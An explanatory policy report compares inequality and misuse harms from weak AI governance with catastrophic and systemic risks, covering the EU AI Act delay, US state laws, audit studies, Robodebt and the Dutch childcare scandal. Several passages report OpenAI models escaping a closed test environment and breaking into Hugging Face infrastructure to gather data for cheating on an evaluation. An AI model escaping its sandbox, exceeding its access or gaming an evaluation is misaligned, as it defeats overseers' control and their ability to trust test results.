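# Inequality and misuse harms from weak AI governance compared with catastrophic and systemic risks

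## Three kinds of harm and the words used for them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, public authorities and company practices that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, on what terms, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Governance is weak when a rule is missing, does not cover the responsible party, goes unenforced, or gives injured people no remedy. The harms that can result vary widely, and economists, computer scientists, lawyers and bank supervisors use different terms for them. A few of these terms, especially "systemic risk", mean different things in different fields.

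Three examples show the range of harm. In the first, a welfare agency's software wrongly marks a man as ineligible for a disability benefit. A caseworker with forty other files confirms the result, and the man falls behind on the rent while he looks for someone who can reverse it. In the second, a fraudster phones a pensioner and uses a clone of her grandson's voice to beg for money after a supposed car crash. The third is larger in scale. An AI model finds flaws in software that banks, hospitals and power companies in a dozen countries share, and attacks follow faster than anyone can repair the flaws.

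The evidence behind these illustrations is uneven. Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts AI tools in social welfare among the real-world harms that civil society groups and experts have documented. Incidents like the phone call have been recorded, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The attack across a dozen countries is hypothetical, but *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts a related, smaller incident from mid-2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to collect data for cheating on an evaluation.

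### Sorting by mechanism

Such cases are better told apart by who acts, whether that person means harm, and how the harm spreads. Size is a poor guide because one faulty benefits system can wrong a hundred thousand people, while a plot to build a biological weapon can fail and injure nobody.

The refused benefit is a *distributional harm*, a loss that falls unequally across people, groups or countries. The actor is usually a *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system, and it causes the harm unintentionally during ordinary work such as paying benefits, hiring or lending. The harm spreads because the software repeats the same mistake in every similar file. Lost work and lack of access to the technology are also distributional harms.

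The phone call is a *misuse harm*, which occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to injure, defraud or abuse others. Misuse harms spread from one victim to the next, and they spread faster as tools get cheaper. Bengio and colleagues note that many tools for making fake content cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and leave the user anonymous. The *developer*, the organisation that trained the model, may never learn of the crime. The pensioner is an *affected third party*, someone harmed by an AI system she never chose to use.

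*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, much of it irreversible. Any definition needs some reference to scale, and some laws set a numerical threshold. The harm may come from a criminal, a state, a careless developer or a system that nobody controls any longer, and it may be intentional or not. In each case, it reaches that scale because it spreads faster than anyone can contain it, for instance through shared software or a pathogen.

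The labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a harm. A terrorist who uses a chatbot for help with a pathogen is misusing it and creating a catastrophic risk. Sexual deepfakes are also misuse, and their harm is unequally distributed because the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe their own three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

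Researchers who study bias in machine learning use two further terms for what the injured person loses. An *allocative harm* is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a benefit, a loan or a job interview. A *representational harm* is a demeaning portrayal, as when an image generator draws criminals mostly with dark skin. The man without his benefit has suffered an allocative harm, which an investigator can measure in money by adding up the missed payments. There is no such sum for a demeaning picture, so comparisons made in money can easily leave out representational harm.

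"Harm" and "risk" also differ. In EU law and in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The man's missed rent is a harm that has already happened, while the attack on a dozen countries is a risk that can only be estimated. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a student paper that draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry (2025) argues that "risk" is the wrong word when certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, because nobody can calculate the probability or impact.

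### Accident, misuse and structure

An older division sorts AI risks by cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts used two categories. *Misuse* covered people who use AI unethically, most clearly those with malicious motives. *Accident* covered systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories capture only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and that policy then concentrates on that step too.

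They added a *structural* perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions about a technology. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped start and widen the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

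They propose a counterfactual test, which is to imagine that one person had behaved better, such as a user who was less malicious or an engineer who was more careful. If the danger would have largely gone away, the misuse or accident view is enough to explain it. If the danger would have stayed about the same because the next person faced the same pressures, the cause is structural.

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better sensors would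 not have changed any of this, but regulation and clear legal liability might have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe class weak governance as a structural cause, and add that the main obstacle to such measures within a country is usually a regulator that lacks money and competence.

The new "structural" category covers more cases but is less precise, and the word can suggest that nobody is to blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries, and that it overlaps with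 misuse and accident. The Uber case illustrates the overlap, because the engineers made a blameworthy choice under pressure. It seems better to ask about structural causes in every case than to treat "structural" as a third category. For the refused benefit, that would mean asking both why the software erred and why the agency bought it without a working appeal procedure.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

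The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives "systemic risk" its narrowest meaning. Article 3, point 65 limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do many different tasks and on which other companies build products. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Point 64 ties "high-impact" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

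The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not AI systems, the finished products that deployers use. A welfare agency's eligibility software therefore does not by itself create systemic risk under the EU definition, no matter how many claimants it harms. It falls under the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, but the EU has postponed those rules.

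Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" in nearly the opposite sense to the EU definition, which starts from what a model can do. They mean risks that result from wide deployment across society and the economy, and their glossary specifies that these arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They put two subjects under the heading, labour markets and human autonomy, and warn readers that the Act uses the term differently.

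The financial meaning is older than both. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reported that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk for the G20 governments as a risk of disruption to financial services. The disruption is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the rest of the economy. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a "domino" model, in which institutions fail one after another because each owes money to the next, from a "tsunami" model, in which one shock hits all of them together.

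AI can contribute to either process. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists five usual sources of systemic financial risk: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes and leverage. A handful of AI suppliers can become single points of failure, and if many banks rely on similar models, they may all make the same trade at the same time. A financial crisis could also start outside finance, if an AI system failed in a power grid or telecoms network and paralysed digital payments.

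Both meanings of "systemic" can apply to a single event. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole, warned about cyberattacks using frontier models. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" between March and June. The ESRB (2026) uses "systemic" in the bankers' sense, but the danger comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is the kind of risk the Act addresses.

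Without a label, *systemic risk* is the possibility of harm that arises from wide deployment or spreads through connected institutions, and the Act's meaning is *systemic risk in the EU sense*. When each scheme's definitions meet the same four events, they part company quickly:

| Event | By mechanism | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Systemic risk in the EU sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
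| Agency software wrongly refuses a benefit | Distributional harm | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Malfunction, if the software runs on general-purpose AI | No |
| Fraudster clones a voice | Misuse harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Not as a rule, since cheap tools suffice |
| Employers adopt AI and hire fewer people | Distributional harm | Structural | Systemic | Doubtful |
| Frontier model attacks banks in many countries | Catastrophic risk, and misuse if a person directs it | Misuse or accident | Malicious use or loss of control | Yes |

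Job losses are the harm most likely to cause confusion. Bengio and colleagues call them systemic because they come from wide adoption, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already named labour displacement as a structural effect. Both descriptions refer to the cause of the losses, while the distributional label refers to who bears them. Several studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found that employment fell among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations. Anyone comparing harms to people needs to know how the losses are distributed, but risks counting the same lost jobs twice, once as inequality and again as systemic risk.

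### Who draws up the categories

Companies write risk classifications for use in their own operations. Domino and Weedon cite IBM's AI Risk Atlas, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and say these serve to set priorities, comply with regulation and provide a common language. Such documents also influence what everyone else regards as a risk because they are widely published.

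Academics tend to build catalogues. The MIT AI Risk Repository pools earlier classifications and sorts their contents twice. One sorting is by cause: whether a human or an AI system acts, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The other is by subject, with 24 types of risk, which experts have since rated, in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
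- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems

Fraud, rising inequality and "governance failure" are three of the 24 types. Governance failure fits awkwardly with the other 23 because it is a condition that can make many of them worse.

Domino and Weedon object that much of the discussion treats risk as a property of the model. Responsibility then goes to the laboratories and the technicians who test models, while rights, accountability and remedy receive less attention. They point to the Hugging Face break-in, where an independent investigation excluded governance even though it described several human design decisions that contributed to the events. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly warns that AI risk management on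 its current path will suit the workflows of large technology companies without reducing harm enough. Fry goes further, arguing that the idea of risk itself carries dominant assumptions about whose interests matter most.

Incidents at frontier laboratories are weak evidence for this, because a technical focus is natural there. The changed scope of the *International AI Safety Report* is better evidence. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they say scientific understanding is most limited. They left the broader concerns to other assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. Harms like that of the man without his benefit are now largely left out of the report, although no new finding about benefits prompted the change.

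Developers can reply that they need categories they can test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires a developer to identify its model's potential systemic risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce it and repeat the process. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must look for others too, including risks to fundamental rights, but the process only works if someone can measure the result. A laboratory can check before release how well a model writes attack code, but it can't check whether a welfare agency that gets the model through a chain of contracts will tell claimants how to appeal.

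That is a fair defence of short lists, but a model's test results before release can differ from its behaviour in use, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer's categories are useful for deciding which tests to run on a model, but no such test can show whether the man can get his benefit back, because that depends on the agency.

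## How to show that weak governance contributed to a harm

To show that weak governance contributed to a harm, an investigator has to find a gap in the rules and show that closing it would have made the harm less likely or less severe. A harm may follow a gap without being caused by it. The man who wrongly lost his disability benefit, for example, might have lost it even under a strict statute if no inspector ever visited the agency.

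Four questions find the gap:

1. Was there a rule that forbade the conduct or required a precaution against it?
2. Did the rule reach the actor who could have prevented the harm?
3. Did anyone enforce it?
4. Could the injured person obtain a remedy, such as a corrected decision or compensation?

Documents are usually enough to answer these questions. For the man who lost his benefit, they would be the statute, the agency's contract with its software supplier, the regulator's budget and case list, and his appeal file. If the answer to any question is no, that is enough to call governance weak. People often stop checking once they find a rule, so a country with a long statute and no inspectors looks better governed than it is.

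The remaining step is to ask whether a feasible stronger rule would have prevented the harm, and what drawbacks it would have had. This test changes the rule and keeps the people as they are, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine a better-behaved person in the same surroundings. The rule has to be feasible because a perfect rule with unlimited inspectors would prevent almost any harm.

Whether weak governance contributed to a harm is nearly always a question of probability. If the harm affects a share r₀ of people without a stronger rule and a share r₁ with it, the rule would have prevented a fraction (r₀ − r₁)/r₀ of the cases. If that fraction is one tenth, weak governance accounts for about a hundred of every thousand injuries, but there is a 90% chance that the rule would have changed nothing for any one victim. The evidence can therefore support a claim about a group without supporting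 the same claim about an individual. If N people face the risk and each injury costs L on average, the rule prevents losses of N(r₀ − r₁)L, which can be compared with its cost, C. That cost includes paperwork and whatever people lose when a useful product is delayed.

### One EU law on several timetables

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers all three kinds of harm, and in July 2026 the EU changed some of its dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the Act's basic structure, delayed some duties and added a ban. The law firm Cooley set the old and new deadlines side by side, and the ones that matter most here are these:

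| Duty or power | Main kind of harm | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and education | Distributional harm | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Misuse harm | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on synthetic content, for systems already on the market | Misuse harm | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
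| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI, including the most capable models | Systemic risk in the EU sense | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those developers' duties | Systemic risk in the EU sense | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The duties for the most capable models thus did not change. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But job applicants rejected by a CV-sorting program have to wait sixteen months longer than planned for the Act's protection.

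The high-risk duties may never apply to some older software. They cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline, and one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt until it is significantly redesigned. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. Cooley lists that date as a new, extended deadline for all such systems, but it appears in the Act's paragraph on systems already on the market, and the 2024 version had the same date. If the welfare agency's eligibility software is already in use and stays unchanged, it need not comply before then.

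In the recitals, which explain the amendment, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to Cooley, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finalised benchmarks under the old timetable. Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through, described it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release as "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape.

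Rights groups rejected this account. In an open letter in November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the wider package, which also affected data protection, the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of simplification, but in January 2026 they raised concerns about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed a Commission proposal to let companies skip public registration when they judge their own system not to be high-risk. Legislators dropped that proposal and kept registration in a simplified form.

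The official reasons for the delay don't include a view that losing a job matters less than a cyberattack. The difference seems to come from the standards and institutions each set of duties needed. General-purpose AI needed one supervisor in Brussels and a code of practice, which was ready in 2025. High-risk systems needed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. But whatever its cause, the delay still disadvantages an applicant who is refused a job in 2027.

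Keeping the old date would probably not have helped that applicant much, since many countries would have had no functioning authority to complain to. Splitting the package is a better candidate for the feasible stronger rule. The Act's high-risk chapter requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and that duty needs no technical standard. The EU could have let it start in August 2026 and delayed the rest, though deployers would have had to provide some notices and staff training. This is the strongest version of the critics' case, and the official reasons for the delay do not address it.

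Keeping the date for frontier models did not guarantee enforcement either. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Remedies are also generally limited. Anyone may complain to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, about matters under its exclusive supervision, but the fines it imposes on suppliers of AI systems go into the EU budget, and people who are harmed depend on national law for compensation. Older protections against discrimination and misuse of personal data continue to apply during the delay, so the rejected applicant still has some legal protection, but the Commission's *AI Act* overview describes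 such existing law as insufficient for AI.

### Frontier laws and discrimination laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive AI statute, but three large states have passed laws that partly fill the gap for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It defines catastrophic risk as a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois SB 315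 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and according to LawFuel a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement during the case. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal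 government. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to a wider worry about overregulation and cites the EU's delay of its own AI rules as one sign of that worry.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty to prevent discrimination, but from January 2027 it requires employers, lenders, landlords and others to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If they refuse someone, they must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the software played. The person can ask to correct wrong data, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

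This law does progressively worse on the four questions. It sets a rule, but the rule's reach is less certain. It covers decisions about public benefits but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and whether a state welfare agency fits that description is open to argument. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must normally give an offender 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs four tenths of one employee. Injured people get no new right to sue and have to rely on existing law, including the state's anti-discrimination act, which the new law leaves in place.

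Some states regulate discrimination by AI as well as catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The catastrophic risk laws SB 53 and RAISE mostly require disclosure, and neither sets a technical safety standard for models. The two areas differ in outside checking. Frontier developers in Illinois will face yearly audits, whereas Colorado has abolished its yearly assessments before anyone had to carry one out.

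Congress could still override much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covers state laws on AI development, so it seems to threaten the frontier laws more than a law about how employers use software. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate that month but expected no quick result. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department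 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot cancel a state statute by itself.

### Which risks federal documents cover

Looking at only a few prominent laws may give a false picture of where official attention goes. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied a wider sample of 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each document on the 24 risks in the MIT repository. A document got the middle score for a risk if it mentioned the risk briefly, and the top score if it clearly described governance measures, typically in a paragraph or more.

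| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 |

Inequality appears in about 5% of the documents and seldom gets more than a few sentences. Discrimination appears less often than fraud or weapons, but the documents that mention it cover it in about as much detail. The counts for fraud and weapons may be swapped, because the study's appendix gives the definition of weapons under the fraud heading and the definition of fraud under the weapons heading. Either way, both counts are higher than those for discrimination and inequality.

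These counts measure only whether a rule exists, and only roughly, because a bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute. The underlying archive also leaves out general laws that don't mention AI. This matters most for discrimination, because the main federal protections are decades-old civil rights statutes. Hung and colleagues make the same point about finance, which appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks, even though general laws regulate banks heavily. In a separate survey, experts gave finance the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. An official can use the mapping to find possible gaps, but would still need to answer the other three questions for each one.

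### Evidence that rules change outcomes

Most new AI duties are too recent to have measurable effects, so better evidence comes from an older industry, mining. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. Relative to the others, mines covered by the requirement had 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

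This almost fully answers the counterfactual question, including the cost. If the effect carried over to the remaining mines, disclosure would have prevented roughly one in eight of their injuries. The design assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is somewhat doubtful because an explosion had killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine, owned by a listed company, a few months before the law passed. Mine operators also report their own injuries and might have begun to hide them, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell too.

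In the AI case, companies faced publicity but had no legal duty to act. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The results became public with the companies' names attached, and all three companies released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++.

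Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, which suggests that being named led the other companies to improve. This evidence is weaker than the mining study's because nobody had tested those two programs earlier. The named companies also knew which set of photographs to expect, and a better score on those photographs does not necessarily mean equal accuracy in real use.

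In both cases someone outside the company could count the errors or injuries, and these were frequent enough for a change to be visible. The same could be true of refused benefits or job applications if agencies and employers had to publish their figures. This method works poorly for catastrophic risk. A state cannot compare the number of AI catastrophes before and after SB 53, so evidence about the frontier laws will have to come from intermediate outcomes, such as whether developers report incidents on time and fix the problems auditors find.

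### The case against stricter rules

Rules also do harm, and the best measurements of that harm come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. This kind of harm is easy to leave out because users never see the products that nobody launches. In medicine or fraud detection, delaying a product can allow harm that it would have prevented.

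The burden may also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers over more customers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, use of these suppliers fell by 15% and concentration in their market rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. Both studies measure C, but neither estimates the value of the privacy that people gained, which belongs on the other side of the comparison.

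The strength of this objection depends on who carries the duty. It is weak against the RAISE Act, whose revenue threshold exempts small companies, but much stronger against rules for high-risk systems, which apply to small software firms and the employers who buy from them. The EU has responded with lighter paperwork and tailored caps on fines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these now extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets.

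A rule can also cost money without achieving its aim. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily assist human judgement, and it leaves employers to decide whether theirs qualifies, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Colorado's law depends on a similar judgement about whether software "materially influences" a decision, but the state's attorney general may issue rules defining the phrase.

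## How to measure harm from automated decisions about people

Wrongful refusals happen often enough to count, but a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of the harm they do. An auditor needs to know whom the system assessed, how many of those people it wrongly refused or accused, whether the errors affected some groups more than others, and how much each error harmed the person involved.

The count has to start from everyone the system judged, because complaint files leave out people who never learned why their money stopped and people who gave up. The auditor also needs a way to find out who was honest without relying on the software. One method is to have experienced caseworkers decide random samples of flagged and unflagged files afresh, without seeing the software's result. If 86% of flagged claimants are innocent, a sample of 400 flagged files should usually give an estimate within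 three or four percentage points of that figure.

### How an accurate system can accuse mostly innocent people

A hypothetical benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% cheat. Its software catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Cheats | Honest claimants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
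| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software gets about 95% of cases right, yet 86% of the people it flags are innocent. A program that flagged nobody would get 99% right. This happens because the base rate, the share of claimants who cheat, is low. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the cheats.

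Now suppose that a minority makes up a fifth of the claimants and cheats no more than anyone else, but the software wrongly flags its honest members twice as often. The overall false-flag rate can stay at 5%:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 792,000 | 198,000 |
| False-flag rate | 4.17% | 8.33% |
| Honest people flagged | 33,000 | 16,500 |
| Cheats caught | 6,400 | 1,600 |
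| Innocent share of those flagged | 84% | 91% |

The total number of people wrongly flagged is still 49,500, so an audit based only on the total would not reveal a change. But a third of them are now from the minority, and 8,250 of those would not have been wrongly flagged at the majority's rate.

An auditor who compares the share of flagged people who are innocent can find a gap between two groups even when the software treats honest people in both identically. If 2% of one group cheated and 1% of the other, 75% of the flagged people in the first group would be innocent, against 86% in the second. That gap comes from the different rates of cheating. For an honest claimant, the false-flag rate, meaning the share of honest people who are flagged, is the better measure because it gives her chance of being wrongly accused.

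### Pricing a wrongful refusal

A flag that only prompts a caseworker to look again may do the claimant no harm. But suppose each flag stops a benefit of €500 a month until the next yearly review, and 40% of the 49,500 wrongly flagged people appeal and recover their money. Each appeal takes 20 hours, which the auditor values at €15 an hour, and the delay adds €100 in overdraft charges. The 19,800 people who appeal therefore lose €400 each, or about €8 million together. The other 29,700 never appeal and lose €6,000 each, or about €178 million together.

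Appeal records are a poor guide to how much people lose. In this example, which uses invented amounts, about 96% of the loss falls on people who appear in no appeal file. The agency keeps their money, so its accounts may even record the errors as savings. Here it stops €48 million in fraud and withholds almost four times as much from honest people. Some losses, such as an eviction or months of fear, have no obvious price, and it is better for an auditor to count them separately than to leave them out.

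### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a system can cause this kind of harm without machine learning. The Department of Human Services built it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's prudential regulator. The scheme relied on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

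Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including the 13 without work. The claimant then seems to have hidden A$13,000, and the department demands benefits back. The method works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular ones. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, called the method "patently unreliable" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

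Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023).

Some claimants appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that struck down averaging, yet the department kept using it for everyone else. The department also hired private debt collectors, and the markers on vulnerable people's files that should have protected them often lapsed. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, the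 year the Federal Court found the method unlawful. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

News reports valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation came to A$112 million, or roughly A$280 a person. The broadcaster SBS reported that the commission advised against a further compensation scheme as too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead. In September 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay another A$475 million.

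### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits case combined discrimination by software with an unusually harsh rule. The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, including about 300 families at one agency in 2014.

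Most of the damage came from what happened after a family was flagged. Under the tax office's "all or nothing" reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a full year's allowance, and over several years the debt often reached tens of thousands of euros. Officials accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office.

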